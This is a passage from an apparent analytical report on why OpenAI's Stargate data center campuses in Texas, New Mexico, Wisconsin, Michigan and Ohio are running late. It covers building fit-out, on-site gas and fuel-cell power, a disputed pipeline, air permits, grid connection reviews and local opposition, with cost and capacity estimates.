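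Measured against Crusoe's original schedule, the six later buildings are expected to be finished about six months late. In March 2025, Crusoe planned to complete them all by mid-2026, and Oracle repeated that target in a September 2025 fact sheet. By January, Construction Owners' *Stargate AI Data Center Nears Completion in Abilene* (2026) gave the end of the year instead, as did Crusoe's March announcement about Microsoft. Epoch AI's own forecast, in its April report, was the third quarter of 2026, but Epoch changed this to the fourth quarter within days.

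On March 10, 17 days before Crusoe's announcement, Oracle posted that the campus "remains on schedule" and that any claim of a delay to its planned capacity was inaccurate. That statement is hard to reconcile with the dates the companies had published, though Oracle may have been referring to a delivery schedule in its contracts, which outsiders can't see.

| Buildings | Earlier published date | Latest evidence | Slip |
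|---|---|---|---|
| First and second | Energized in first half of 2025 | Energized by about June 2025 | None |
| Third and fourth | March 21, 2026, in state filings | Still under construction on June 9, according to Crusoe; delivered by September 10 | 80 to 173 days |
| Fifth and sixth | Mid-2026 | Delivered by September 10 | Up to about 10 weeks |
| Seventh and eighth | Mid-2026 | Probably running by late 2026; not confirmed | About 4 to 6 months |

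The table somewhat overstates Crusoe's delays. Crusoe's mid-2026 target was for completing the buildings. Oracle then needs time to get the chips working, which took about three months in the first building. By that measure, the third and fourth buildings may hardly have been late.

### What slowed the later buildings

Cleanview presents Abilene as a warning about on-site power but doesn't name a cause for the delay to the third and fourth buildings. Its larger argument fits Abilene less well than it fits some other Stargate sites, because Abilene was never meant to run on gas alone. Crusoe's 2025 plan included a 1.2 GW grid connection, with gas turbines as a backup.

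The satellite images suggest that fitting out the buildings took much of the time. w.media's *Crusoe tops off final AI data center in Abilene, Texas* (2025) reports that Crusoe had raised the frame of the eighth and last building by November 18, 2025, about a year before the campus was due to be finished. In mid-January, the third building appeared to have all its power and cooling equipment and the fourth had about 80% of its chillers, but the later buildings had few or none. By late July, all the buildings had roofs and the large substation looked complete, but crews were still fitting out the last four buildings.

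The power supply seems to have been further along. The site's older 200 MW substation could supply only the first two buildings, so the rest needed the gas plant or the new 1 GW substation. The new substation looked nearly finished in January and the gas plant looked finished by March 24, a month before Oracle's post showed that only two buildings were running. Satellite images can't show whether a substation is live, so power may still have caused delays that outsiders couldn't see.

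The fifth and sixth buildings took at most about 15 months from their filed start dates to delivery, about the same as the second, so the later buildings were not dramatically slower than the early ones. Crusoe's schedule assumed that six buildings could be finished at once at close to the pace of the fastest one, and Crusoe couldn't quite do that. If fit-out was the main problem, a smaller site with power already connected would have faced it too, but with far less equipment to install.

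## On-site gas power and the New Mexico pipeline

Crusoe planned to run Abilene on the grid, with gas turbines as a backup. OpenAI's partners chose on-site power as the main supply at three later Stargate campuses, in Shackelford and Milam counties in Texas and Doña Ana County in New Mexico. Cleanview counts 6.8 GW of generation that Stargate developers are building for themselves, more than the peak demand of any American city except New York. The New Mexico campus has had the most trouble. Its first buildings are up but still had no electricity in early November.

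### What an on-site plant needs

Developers build on-site power plants mainly to save time, because a utility may need years to connect a gigawatt-sized customer. The plant saves time only if it is ready before the grid connection would have been, and a plant that runs without the grid has to do several jobs that a utility normally does.

The generators need fuel, which at this scale usually requires a new gas pipeline with its own route, landowners and regulators. They also emit pollutants, so the developer needs an air permit, and the time it takes to get one varies widely. Texas approved Crusoe's application for a 360 MW plant in six days. In New Jersey, the developer of the Nebius data center ordered 400 MW of engines from a maker of cruise ship engines, but by mid-2026 it had repeatedly failed to get a permit. Cleanview reports that if the state won't grant a "minor" permit, the developer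 will have to request a "major" one, which would take years.

The plant also needs spare generators, because it has no grid to fall back on when a generator breaks down. Spare capacity costs less with small generators. A hypothetical site that needs 1,000 MW could run on three 400 MW turbines, with a fourth to cover a breakdown, so the developer would have to buy 1,600 MW. With 4 MW engines, 250 could carry the load and 25 spares would be plenty, for a total of 1,100 MW. In Shackelford County, the developer Vantage ordered 2.58 GW of engines for a campus of about 2 GW, a margin of 29%. In New Mexico the margin is about 12%, if Epoch AI is right that the campus will draw 2.2 GW.

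Sudden swings in demand are harder to plan for. During training, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause together to exchange results, so a campus's demand can jump or drop within seconds. On the public grid, many power plants and customers absorb each swing. A plant with one customer has to absorb it alone, and if it can't, the voltage or frequency drifts and equipment shuts down to prevent damage. Developers can smooth these swings by adding batteries or giving the chips dummy work during the pauses. Cleanview argues that the Stargate plants use designs unproven above a few dozen megawatts.

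### Four kinds of generator

A combined-cycle plant burns gas in a large turbine and uses the hot exhaust to make steam for a second turbine. It gets more electricity from the gas than other turbines do, and utilities rely heavily on it. But Cleanview puts the wait for a new one at up to seven years. The three main manufacturers suffered when a gas boom collapsed in the early 2000s, and this time they have mostly raised prices instead of expanding production.

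Seven years is no better than the worst waits for a grid connection, so OpenAI's partners bought smaller machines.

| Type | How it works | Size of one unit | Time to get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined-cycle turbine | Gas turbine plus steam turbine | Several hundred MW | Up to 7 years |
| Aeroderivative turbine | Adapted jet engine | About 36 MW at Abilene | About 15 months at Abilene, from first order to a finished-looking plant |
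| Reciprocating engine | Pistons, as in a car | About 3.9 MW in Shackelford County | At most about 18 months for the first units, judging by Vantage's schedule |
| Fuel cell | Chemical reaction without a flame | About 1.1 MW in Doña Ana County | About 3 years to install all 2,462 MW, as planned |

Only the combined-cycle figure is a general waiting time. Each of the others comes from a single project, and two of them are plans. They may also be out of date, because the wait for aeroderivative turbines grew quickly once AI developers started buying them. Fuel cells are the least tested choice at this size. Before the AI boom, Bloom Energy, which is supplying the New Mexico campus, generally sold systems under 10 MW.

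### What on-site power costs

Chase Lochmiller, Crusoe's chief executive, told Stanford students that the company's data centers cost $19.2 billion per gigawatt, including the gas plants. Cleanview compares this with $9-11 billion for a typical "powered shell", a data center building without chips. Lochmiller's figure presumably leaves out the chips as well. The gas plants are unlikely to account for the whole difference of $8-10 billion per gigawatt, because new gas plants in the United States have generally cost about $2-3 billion per gigawatt.

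Some of the gap may come from the two ways of counting a gigawatt. Cleanview doesn't specify whether either figure refers to IT power or facility power. Abilene has 824 MW of IT power and 1.2 GW of facility power. If Lochmiller was counting IT power, the cost per gigawatt of facility power would be:

$19.2 billion × 824 ÷ 1,200 = about $13.2 billion

If the $9-11 billion counts facility power, the difference shrinks to $2-4 billion, about what a gas plant should cost. Crusoe's buildings may also have more cooling equipment than a typical shell, and Abilene needed a large substation as well as turbines. On-site power probably adds a few billion dollars per gigawatt, well short of doubling the price.

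A developer might pay the extra cost to open a year sooner, but it risks paying and still having to wait.

### Project Jupiter

The developers call the Doña Ana County campus, near Santa Teresa on the Mexican border, Project Jupiter. *Pipeline for $165 Billion Oracle Data Center Delayed to Next Year* (Stan, 2026) reports that Stack Infrastructure and BorderPlex Digital Assets have talked of investing up to $165 billion in four buildings on 1,400 acres. Oracle will rent the campus and OpenAI will use the chips. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects that the campus will have computing power equivalent to 5.1 million H100 chips by the end of 2028, five times as much as the original Abilene campus.

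The developers first planned to use gas turbines, with diesel generators as a backup. In April 2026, under public pressure, they switched to about 2.45 GW of Bloom fuel cells. Oracle says the switch will cut nitrogen oxide emissions by about 92%, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Oracle's 2.45 GW Data Center Is Waiting on a 17-Mile Pipeline* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's reporting and regulatory filings. But the fuel cells still turn natural gas into carbon dioxide. D'Ammassa's *Project Jupiter air permit hearing set for October in Sunland Park* (2026) reports projected greenhouse gas emissions of 10.1 million tons a year. That is more than Albuquerque and Las Cruces emit together, according to KANW's *NM Environment Department schedules October hearing for Project Jupiter air quality permit* (2026).

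The switch also left the campus just as dependent on a pipeline. Transwestern, a subsidiary of the Texas company Energy Transfer, wants to lay about 17 miles of pipe, known as the Green Chile Project, for roughly $60 million. It would carry 400,000 dekatherms of gas a day, according to KANW's *NM state land commissioner rejects application for gas pipeline* (2026). A dekatherm is a unit of energy equal to about 0.293 megawatt-hours (MWh), so the pipeline's capacity is easy to compare with the needs of the fuel cells:

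Gas delivered: 400,000 × 0.293 = about 117,000 MWh a day

Electricity at full output: 2,450 MW × 24 hours = 58,800 MWh a day

Fuel cells with a realistic electrical efficiency of 50% would use the whole flow. A much smaller supply could run only part of the campus.

### The land commissioner's refusals

Most of the route crosses federal or private land. The federal Bureau of Land Management put its share, about 16 miles, through a 14-day review, according to Construction Owners' *BLM expedites Green Chile pipeline review*. The dispute is over a stretch of state land that is 0.6 miles long, according to the State Land Office in the Los Alamos Daily Post's *New Mexico Land Commissioner Garcia Richard Again Denies Request* (2026). That is about 3% of the route. New Mexico holds such land in trust to earn money for schools and other public institutions, and an elected land commissioner decides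 who may use it.

The commissioner, Stephanie Garcia Richard, refused the pipeline in March 2026 and again in a letter dated July 14. She wrote that the pipeline would benefit investors and developers but bring "no significant benefits for state lands". She also called the burden on New Mexico's water and natural resources "extreme", and said approval would mean "literally doubling down on dangerous emissions". Oracle says the campus will use a negligible amount of water. Energy Transfer could perhaps address her complaint about benefits by offering to pay more, but that would not resolve her objection to the emissions.

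On August 14, Transwestern told federal regulators that it expected the pipeline to enter service on February 1, 2027, instead of August 15, 2026, a delay of 170 days. Oracle had warned the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) in May that "time is of the essence".

SemiAnalysis, which forecasts data center construction, estimated in July that the lack of gas could delay the campus much longer, by one to two years, according to ServerNews' *Четыре плана «Б» и все провальные* (2026). Transwestern had applied to FERC under a fast procedure that lets a company build if nobody objects within 60 days. Some parties objected, and the deadline for resolving their objections passed on May 13. SemiAnalysis estimated that the full review that follows would take 18 to 24 months. Transwestern conceded that the pipeline didn't qualify for an exemption from FERC's control. The preferred detour around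 the state land had failed to win approval, a landowner had refused to allow another, and nobody had properly studied a third.

If the full review takes that long, FERC will decide between November 2027 and May 2028, which makes the February date impossible. But FERC seems to be moving faster, since it had already produced an environmental review by October 6. Bowling (2026), in *New Mexico AG challenges federal commission's review of proposed Project Jupiter*, reports that New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, called the review "inadequate" that day. Federal approval might also allow the pipeline despite Garcia Richard's refusal. In *PennEast Pipeline Co. v. New Jersey* (2021), the US Supreme Court ruled that a pipeline company with a FERC certificate can take state land, though it has to pay for the land and may have to go to court first.

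*Sanchez Wins New Mexico Land Commissioner Race* (Beckett, 2026) reports that voters chose Juan de Jesus Sanchez III in November to succeed Garcia Richard, and that he wants new rules for data centers. Waiting for a friendlier commissioner may therefore not work.

### The air permit

Even with a pipeline, the developers can't install the fuel cells without an air permit. Yucca Growth Infrastructure, which is responsible for the power plant, applied in April 2026 to run up to 2,275 clusters of fuel cells. In July, the state Environment Department scheduled a public hearing in Sunland Park for October (Bowling, 2026, *NM Environment Department schedules October hearing for Project Jupiter air quality permit*). Yucca's lawyer, Jennifer Bradfute, then told a scheduling meeting that her client stood to lose $325 million a month starting in November (KANW, 2026).

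In August the process stopped. Two environmental groups accused the hearing officer, Max Shepard, of bias toward Yucca. Shepard stepped down the night before the New Mexico Supreme Court paused the case, according to Salas of KRWG. The court denied a request to resume part of it, according to Bowling (2026) in *New Mexico's top court denies Project Jupiter request*. On September 17 it rejected two challenges to the project and let permitting continue, according to KSFR's *New Mexico Supreme Court rejects 2 Project Jupiter challenges* (2026).

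The state then had about two months to hold a hearing and decide by November 23. At the end of October, neither the department nor a hearing officer would rule on whether that was realistic, according to Searchlight New Mexico's *Tensions increase over tight timeline for Project Jupiter's air quality permit* (2026). In early November the developers, who had been pressing for speed, joined the state in asking to postpone the hearing. It was the first time they had sought to delay the permit, according to Gentin's *State, developers ask to delay public hearing on Project Jupiter* (2026). The November 23 deadline has passed, and the state does not seem to have announced a decision.

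Oracle has told commissioners that the campus will have to buy power from the grid if the state refuses the permit. That would bring back the wait that on-site power was meant to avoid. It would also require further discussion with the commission, whose chair pointed out that the project's bond agreements are based on generating power on site.

### What the force majeure notice means

On September 24, six days after CNBC's report on the small sites, Bloomberg reported that Oracle had sent the developer a notice of force majeure, a contract clause that excuses a party from an obligation because of events outside its control. According to *Oracle issues 'force majeure' notice to developer of New Mexico data center* (Wheatley, 2026), the notice could let Oracle delay its payments if the campus isn't online by its 2028 target date.

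Oracle hasn't canceled its lease or tried to leave the deal, and it told CNBC that "Project Jupiter remains on our planned schedule". Contracts often require a company to give notice soon after it learns of a problem, so a careful tenant might send a notice while still hoping to open on time. The developer could also dispute whether the clause applies. Blue Owl, the investment firm whose subsidiary received the notice, said the notice did not change the financial commitments to the project.

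Investors were less calm, and Oracle's shares fell more than 3%. Oracle has a strong reason to protect its cash, because it spent $5 billion more than it brought in during its latest quarter. Jackson Ader, an analyst at KeyBanc, said its cash position was the weakest of the major cloud companies. Oracle might want this protection even if it thought a delay was fairly unlikely, but it probably wouldn't have risked alarming investors if it thought one was very unlikely.

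### Gas by truck

Oracle may truck gas to the site until the pipeline is ready. It has fueled a data center in Salt Lake City this way for more than a year, according to Gentin (2026), in *Oracle to consider delivering natural gas by truck to Project Jupiter*, an account of an October Bloomberg report. Trucked gas costs about four times as much as pipeline gas, but the price may not be the main problem. Suppose pipeline gas costs $3 per dekatherm and trucked gas costs $12. If 2,450 MW of fuel cells use 400,000 dekatherms a day, then 100 MW use about 16,300, and trucking adds:

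16,300 × $9 × 30 days = about $4.4 million a month

Bradfute's figure of $325 million a month is about $13 million for each 100 MW. Yucca's losses aren't the same as Oracle's, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that buying gas at a high price costs much less than going without it.

The number of trucks is a bigger problem. SemiAnalysis estimated that each 100 MW would need about 55 tankers a day, according to ServerNews.

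| Capacity running | Tankers per day |
|---|---|
| 25 MW | 14 |
| 100 MW | 55 |
| 200 MW | 110 |
| 2,450 MW | About 1,350 |

The full campus would need almost one tanker a minute, day and night. SemiAnalysis thought trucks could supply 100-200 MW at best, or 4% to 8% of the campus, and the largest such project it knew of in the United States was designed for 135 MW. Trucked gas could still be enough for Oracle to open part of one building and announce that the campus was running. The fuel cells would still need an air permit, wherever the gas came from.

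### Is the campus late?

| Milestone | Earlier published date | Latest evidence | Slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline in service | August 15, 2026 | February 1, 2027 | 170 days |
| First fuel cells running | About October 2026 | Construction of the plant had not begun by mid-October | Unknown |
| Air permit decision | November 23, 2026 | State and developers asked to postpone the hearing | Unknown |
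| First computing capacity | First half of 2027 | SemiAnalysis expects a delay of one to two years | One to two years, if it is right |
| Campus online | 2028 | 2028, according to Oracle | None so far |

The pipeline and the power plant are both late. Construction of the plant had not started as of October (Gentin, 2026, *Oracle touts Project Jupiter benefits during tour as wrangling over power continues*). Oracle now looks very unlikely to keep its promise to deliver some capacity in the first half of 2027, but the campus could still partly meet its 2028 target. If the permit came through in the spring of 2027 and the first fuel cells took nine months to install, which is only a guess, part of the campus could be running in early 2028, on trucked gas if necessary.

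Yucca said in its permit application that it expected to finish the fuel-cell plant in November 2029, according to Nexithon Technologies. If that is correct, the developers weren't planning on full power for the whole campus in 2028, so Oracle's statement that it is on schedule may refer only to the first phase.

New Mexico is the clearest case so far of a Stargate campus where power, rather than construction, is the main obstacle, but the pipeline doesn't necessarily explain OpenAI's interest in small sites. OpenAI expected no computing capacity from the campus before 2027, so the pipeline can't have caused a shortage in September 2026. By September, however, the company had known about the first refusal for almost six months, and it could have been worried about having too little capacity in 2027 and 2028.

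### Shackelford and Milam counties

Vantage had planned to hand over the first Shackelford County building in the second half of 2026. With less than a month of the year left, it doesn't seem to have announced a handover, so SynMax's estimate of 2027 now looks more likely. Oracle is already having gas trucked to the site, according to Nexithon Technologies, which is a sign of progress because Oracle would hardly pay four times the normal price unless it had generators there to test or run. The trucks also suggest that the permanent gas supply isn't fully ready. Even if Vantage hands over the building in December, Oracle will still need time to get the chips working, so OpenAI probably won't have much use of it before 2027.

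The October 2026 date for the first Milam County building has passed with no apparent announcement of an opening, so it may well be late. The evidence is thin, however, and in April Epoch AI didn't know what kind of generators the site would use. The October date could also refer only to the shell, as the March dates for the third and fourth buildings at Abilene probably did. If so, the developer may have finished the shell on time but still have months of work left before any chips can run.

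## Grid connections and public permission

Three of OpenAI's Stargate campuses will take their power from the public grid: Port Washington in Wisconsin, Saline Township in Michigan and Lordstown in Ohio. Together they account for just under a third of the program's planned capacity. Their developers don't need a gas pipeline or a permit for a large power plant, but they depend on a utility, which may need permission of its own. At Port Washington, state regulators made the power line company restart the approval process in August 2026, so the campus will probably open late.

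### How a large customer gets grid power

A customer first tells the local utility how much power it wants, where and when. At Port Washington the utility is We Energies, which concluded that its own network couldn't supply the campus, according to the Public Service Commission of Wisconsin's *Ozaukee Co. Distribution Interconnection Project*. We Energies passed the request to American Transmission Company (ATC), which owns the high-voltage lines in the eastern half of the state.

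Engineers then add the new customer to a computer model of the grid to find out which equipment would overload during the hours of highest demand or if a line or transformer failed. If another large customer nearby changes its plans, they may have to repeat the study. Vantage Data Centers, which is building the Port Washington campus, told the US Senate that connection studies can take several years and that repeating them adds to the delay.

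Before construction begins, the customer and the utility also have to settle who pays for new equipment, how much the customer must pay if it uses less power than it asked for, and what security it must post in case it leaves. For major new lines, the utility also needs approval from a state commission, which decides whether the lines are necessary and where they should go.

The Public Service Commission of Wisconsin first rules on whether an application is complete. It then has 180 days to decide, and its chair can add another 180, according to its *PSC Statement on Ozaukee County Distribution Interconnection Project* (2026).

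### Why a gigawatt needs new lines

Higher-voltage lines carry more power. The Central Pines Regional Council, a planning body in North Carolina, estimates that a 230-kilovolt (kV) line can carry about 750 MW and a 500 kV line about 2.1 GW. A 25 MW site would use about 3% of the smaller line's capacity, which a utility may well have to spare. The Port Washington campus needs 1,300 MW in its first phase. On 230 kV lines, that would take:

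1,300 ÷ 750 = 1.7, so two lines, plus a third in case one fails

No utility keeps a gigawatt of capacity idle in one place. We Energies' largest customer today uses less than 100 MW (Schulz, 2026, *Reworked Port Washington Transmission Line Could Be Wisconsin’s Costliest Ever*). The Port Washington campus could eventually need 3,500 MW. Tom Content, who runs the Citizens Utility Board of Wisconsin, a consumer group, compared that to "putting 35 steel mills onto the farm fields".

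Sudden swings in a campus's demand are a problem for the grid as well as for on-site plants. ATC plans to spend about $1.1 billion on a system at a Port Washington substation to handle them. The grid could usually absorb the smaller swings from a 25 MW site.

A small connection can still need a new line and state approval. In Sheboygan County, ATC asked the Public Service Commission of Wisconsin in January 2024 for permission to build a 138 kV line for a customer of a small city utility, at a cost of $33.5-39.2 million. A small site saves the most time where existing lines have enough spare capacity to serve it.

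### Current waiting times

Grid operators publish much more about connection waits for power plants than for data centers, so individual projects are the best guide. ATC applied for the Port Washington lines in September 2025 and expected them to be in service by December 2027, 27 months later. The Public Service Commission of Wisconsin approved another ATC project, in Columbia and Dodge counties, in November 2025, and ATC expected to finish it 20 months later, in July 2027, according to the commission's *Dodge County Distribution Interconnection Project*. Neither figure includes the engineering studies that came before each application.

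Loudoun County, Virginia, has the world's densest cluster of data centers, and the Central Pines Regional Council gives 2028 as the earliest date for new power lines there. In Texas, the grid operator, ERCOT, recently began putting qualifying connection requests of 75 MW or more into a single study (Zenkin, 2026), so past waits there may not predict future ones well.

The longest grid-connection waits that people cite are for power plants. The Compute Law Blog cites a national median of more than four years from request to operation for plants built between 2018 and 2024, and more than eight years in 2025 for PJM, the country's largest grid operator. Data centers don't join that queue unless they build generation that connects to the grid, but it affects them indirectly, because a utility can't promise a gigawatt until it has enough power plants to supply it.

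### How the Port Washington lines went back to the start

Vantage is building four data centers at Port Washington, just north of Milwaukee, for Oracle and OpenAI. ATC's first application to connect them covered 90 to 107 miles of new and upgraded lines and four or five substations. The commission ruled the application complete on December 15, 2025.

ATC then kept changing the plan. It redrew routes and added temporary lines to prevent outages during construction, Wisconsin Watch (2026) reported. By August it had filed or refiled 564 documents, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Regulators Force Do-Over For $1.7 Billion Data Center Power Line Plan* (2026). The judge in the case said the scattered revisions put an "unreasonable burden" on the public and the commission's staff. People submitted more than 2,500 comments in about a week, TMJ4 News reported, and many commenters wanted the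 process to start again.

On August 6, the three commissioners unanimously withdrew their finding that the application was complete. ATC had to file a new application in a new case, although the commission had not rejected the lines themselves. Summer Strand, the commission's chair, called the application a cautionary tale about "unrealistic and unreasonable" hopes of getting power quickly from a process that is meant to be careful.

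ATC called its revisions routine. Its lawyers said the commission had never withdrawn such a finding and had recently approved a solar farm whose developer moved a substation late in the review. Their complaint about consistency is fair, but the judge, the commission's staff and the consumer group had all found the application hard to follow, and none of them was trying to stop the data center.

Some of the changes may have been attempts to satisfy the neighbors. Halbig Ziehm reports in *Data center power line foes gird for PSC battle* that towns, a land trust and residents wanted ATC to use an existing power line corridor. Vantage sided with them, telling TMJ4 News that it "fully supports the alternative ATC transmission route" and would formally intervene in the case. Vantage presumably cared more about getting a route approved quickly than about which route it was.

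ATC applied again in mid-September. According to its *Ozaukee County Distribution Interconnection Project*, the company dropped one disputed stretch, and its preferred southern route now mostly follows existing corridors. But ATC argues that the new lines won't fit entirely inside those corridors, so some landowners will still have to give up land. As of early December, the commission doesn't seem to have ruled on the new application.

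The estimated price went up from $1.39-1.67 billion to $2.48-2.72 billion. Nearly all of the increase seems to come from the $1.1 billion stabilizing system:

$2.48 billion − $1.1 billion = $1.38 billion

$2.72 billion − $1.1 billion = $1.62 billion

The remainder almost exactly matches the old estimate for lines and substations. Even so, the new total, which excludes power plants, is about $2 billion per gigawatt, close to the $2-3 billion that a new gas plant has generally cost.

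### When the campus could get power

Oracle and OpenAI had planned to start using the campus in the second half of 2027. The research firm Aterio thinks they may miss that date, according to ServerNews' *Крупный ИИ ЦОД Oracle в Висконсине не хотят подключать к электросети* (2026), which relays an October report by The Register. Aterio set out three cases, and the last column compares the date of full power in each with ATC's original date of December 2027.

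| Aterio's case | First power | Full power | Slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest | October 2027 | August 2028 | 8 months |
| More realistic | December 2027 | October 2028 | 10 months |
| Slow review | June 2028 | April 2029 | 16 months |

The middle case looks slightly optimistic. ATC now expects to start construction 31 days after it gets a written order and to finish about 17 months later. Suppose the commission takes three months to find the new application complete, as it did the first time, and then uses its standard 180 days:

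Mid-December 2026 + 180 days + 31 days + 17 months = mid-December 2028

That would be a one-year delay. If the chair extended the review by the full 180 days, the lines would be ready around June 2029. The commission could also move faster, since its staff already know most of the project.

The August vote caused only part of the delay. ATC had hoped to begin construction in May 2026. By the summer it was planning to begin in December and still finish by the end of 2027, which left about a year for work that it now expects to take 17 months. Content wondered whether ATC would have to pay "double overtime or triple overtime" to build so fast. On a 17-month schedule, lines started in December 2026 would have been ready around May 2028, so the project was probably about five months behind before the commissioners voted.

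If Vantage can get some power early, the computers will be delayed less than the power lines. In Aterio's middle case, Oracle begins adding most of the load in the first quarter of 2028, after several weeks of testing. Vantage began construction in early 2026. The first building at Abilene took 16 months from land clearing to full operation. At that pace, Vantage's first building could be ready in mid-2027 and then wait about half a year for electricity. The later buildings may hardly have to wait, because Epoch AI didn't expect the whole campus to be finished until the end of 2028.

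Vantage and its partners have said little about the delay. In late July, about a week before the vote, We Energies told investors that the project was on schedule, according to Wisconsin Watch's *We Energies says Oracle dispute won't derail Port Washington data center* (2026). After the vote, spokespeople for the developers did not immediately respond to Wisconsin Public Radio. Construction continued, and residents toured the site in September (Campos, *Port Washington residents get first look inside Wisconsin's $15-billion Vantage data center*, 2026).

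When CNBC reported the search for small sites six weeks after the vote, OpenAI had no approved way to power its campuses in New Mexico and Wisconsin, which had a combined planned capacity of 3.5 GW. This made a shortage in 2027 and 2028 more likely.

### Who pays for the grid

Higher electricity bills are probably the opponents' most effective argument, because they affect even people who live far from any data center. Transmission companies normally recover the cost of new lines from all customers. Under the federal formula that applies to ATC, a data center pays no share until it draws power, according to WisBusiness' *Data center critics alarmed by ATC’s plans to add $2B+ in transmission*. The Wisconsin commission's staff estimated that We Energies customers will have paid an extra $112-117 million for transmission by 2028.

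The companies say they will cover the costs they cause. In March 2026, OpenAI, Oracle and five other technology companies signed a White House pledge to supply or buy all the new generation they need and to pay for the grid upgrades needed to deliver it, according to the law firm Nixon Peabody (2026). Under ATC's new application, Oracle would pay for the whole $1.1 billion stabilizing system. But Content pointed out that federal regulators will decide who pays, because they set transmission rates. The state commission can't make Oracle pay for the lines, so as a stopgap it ordered We Energies in May to charge data centers a minimum amount for transmission, based on the power they expect to use.

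It is also hard to tell which costs the campus causes. According to Kiefer, the regional grid operator approved new lines and substations in eastern Wisconsin in 2024, before Port Washington's council approved the data center. Other customers might have needed some of that equipment eventually.

Oracle has been less willing to post collateral. The commission requires it from data center companies with a credit rating below A-, and Oracle's is BBB. The collateral would cover the power plants and lines that We Energies builds for the campus, worth about $7 billion, so that other customers wouldn't have to pay for them if Oracle left. Oracle said that providing it could cost more than $100 million a year, and on June 19 it asked a county court to strike down the requirement. Vantage and We Energies' parent company also objected, arguing that such rules would "significantly narrow the pool of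 investors" for data centers in Wisconsin, WisPolitics reported.

Zenkin argues that Oracle's complaint is weaker than it sounds, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft accepted the same credit threshold in Indiana. The collateral is unusually large, however, since the same campus might need only about $1 billion with another utility. A cost of $100 million a year is under 1% of what Vantage is spending to build the campus, so it is unlikely to stop the project. But Oracle was already short of cash, and the dispute gave it another reason not to hurry.

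### Water, air and the view from the porch

Some neighbors of the Port Washington campus also objected to high-voltage lines over their homes and yards, and others worried about water. The mayor said the campus would use at most 10,000 gallons a day for cooling, but the environmental group Clean Wisconsin estimated up to 54,000, according to The Daily Cardinal's *Wisconsin's latest data center battleground* (2025). A typical American household uses about 300 gallons a day, so even the higher figure is only about as much as 180 homes use.

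Developers mainly respond to concerns about water use with closed-loop cooling, which doesn't evaporate water. At least six of the seven Stargate sites will use it, according to Epoch AI. It takes more electricity than evaporative cooling, so a developer that uses it needs more power from the grid.

The air permit is for 45 backup diesel generators. An engineering firm working for environmental groups found that the generators could exceed limits on nitrogen oxides, according to Development Docket's *Port Washington's $15 Billion Vantage Data Center Seeks Air Permits* (2026). They total about 87 MW, less than 7% of what the campus will need, so they could power only a small part of it while Oracle waits for the lines.

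Taxes were also contentious. Vantage agreed to pay $175 million upfront for water, sewer, power and other improvements, but the city will pay it back over 20 years through a special tax district, Construction Owners reported. Critics saw that as a subsidy. Police made arrests at council meetings, opponents tried to recall an official, and voters passed a referendum on tax benefits by a wide margin, according to *Wisconsin versus AI Goliath Part II* (Lansing, 2026). This opposition did not stop construction, and it delayed the campus less than problems with a power line company's paperwork did.

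A similar but larger case in Virginia was the Digital Gateway, a plan for 37 data centers in Prince William County that residents had fought for years. In March 2026, a state appeals court threw out the land's rezoning because a county clerk had missed a 2023 email from the *Washington Post* about a public notice. The county gave up its appeal two weeks later, Sightline Climate reported. A developer can win a rezoning vote and still lose the project years later over a procedural mistake, which organized opponents are the most likely to find.

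### Saline Township and Lordstown

In September 2025, the board of Saline Township, Michigan, voted 4-1 against rezoning farmland for a 1.4 GW campus. Residents worried about the area's rural character, their wells and their electricity bills. The landowners and the developer, Related Digital, sued, arguing that the township was illegally excluding a legitimate land use. The board settled within weeks, allowing the campus with limits on noise and water use. Related Digital agreed to pay about $14 million for fire services, farmland preservation and other local purposes.

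The state's utility regulator approved the power contracts that December, without the full hearing that Michigan's attorney general, Dana Nessel, wanted. The utility, DTE Energy, will supply all the power, and the project will pay for batteries to support it. Epoch AI found foundation work in a satellite image from March, and no published date seems to have changed. The township's refusal may have delayed the developer by a few weeks. A small township can't easily afford a long lawsuit against a multibillion-dollar project, so a local refusal may delay a campus less than a state regulator postponing approval.

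Lordstown is harder to assess because it never had a clear schedule of its own. OpenAI said Lordstown and the Milam County campus in Texas could reach a combined 1.5 GW by 2027. The Lordstown site is mainly a factory where SoftBank and Foxconn will make AI servers and data center equipment, and its data center will probably need no more than 0.3 GW. By February 2026, crews had cleared some land there, but Epoch AI saw no large data center under construction.

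Lordstown has since banned future data centers. It isn't clear whether the ban would prevent SoftBank from adding one to its factory site, and Epoch AI still lists the project. The factory already has a substation, so power will probably be easier to get than permission. The 2027 target now looks doubtful, though mostly because the much larger Milam County campus probably won't be finished until late 2028.

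### The politics after November 2026

In late October, Garrick Rochow, the head of the Michigan utility CMS Energy, blamed political "spin" for setbacks in getting permits and predicted progress after the midterm elections (Martucci, *CMS Energy CEO predicts data center ‘progress’ after midterms*, 2026). On November 3, voters in 10 states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centers, by CNBC's count, and the industry won only one, in Harwood, North Dakota (Political Wire, *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*, 2026).

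Before the vote, utility executives boasted to investors about how many data centers wanted power. Lutz (2026) found in *2026 Q3 earnings roundup* that after the vote they talked more about other sources of growth, affordable bills and good relations with incoming officials. This may be only a change of tone, but a utility that worries about its next rate case has less reason to rush a data center's connection.

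The votes came too late to explain any delay that OpenAI knew about in September, and they mostly threaten projects that don't yet have permission. OpenAI's newer campuses in Georgia and southern Ohio are probably more at risk than the original seven, because their developers will need approvals for years.

Texas could matter more because the governor-elect has pledged to pause data center approvals and three Stargate campuses are in the state. All three are under construction, so a pause on new projects might not affect them. A broader pause that covered air permits or grid connections could delay their later buildings. A proposed moratorium in Virginia would not directly affect any of the seven Stargate sites, but it would matter as a precedent because no state has more experience with data centers.

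In May, Nixon Peabody counted more than a dozen moratorium bills across the country and more than 140 local groups blocking or delaying about $60 billion of investment. Most bills like these never become law, and developers can often move a project to a friendlier county. Moving is much harder once a company has spent two years getting a gigawatt of grid power to one site.

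## Shortages of electrical equipment and workers

Even with an approved power line and a finished building shell, a campus still needs many pieces of electrical equipment between the line and the chips, and workers to install them, and both are scarce. Analysts and developers often blame these shortages for late data centers, but there is much less evidence that the shortages delayed particular OpenAI sites.

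### From the power line to the chip

Electricity typically reaches a large campus at more than 100,000 volts. A large power transformer at the substation lowers this to a medium voltage, often tens of thousands of volts. Switchgear, a set of heavy-duty switches and circuit breakers, divides the power among the buildings and cuts off any circuit with a fault. Smaller transformers beside each building lower the voltage to a few hundred volts.

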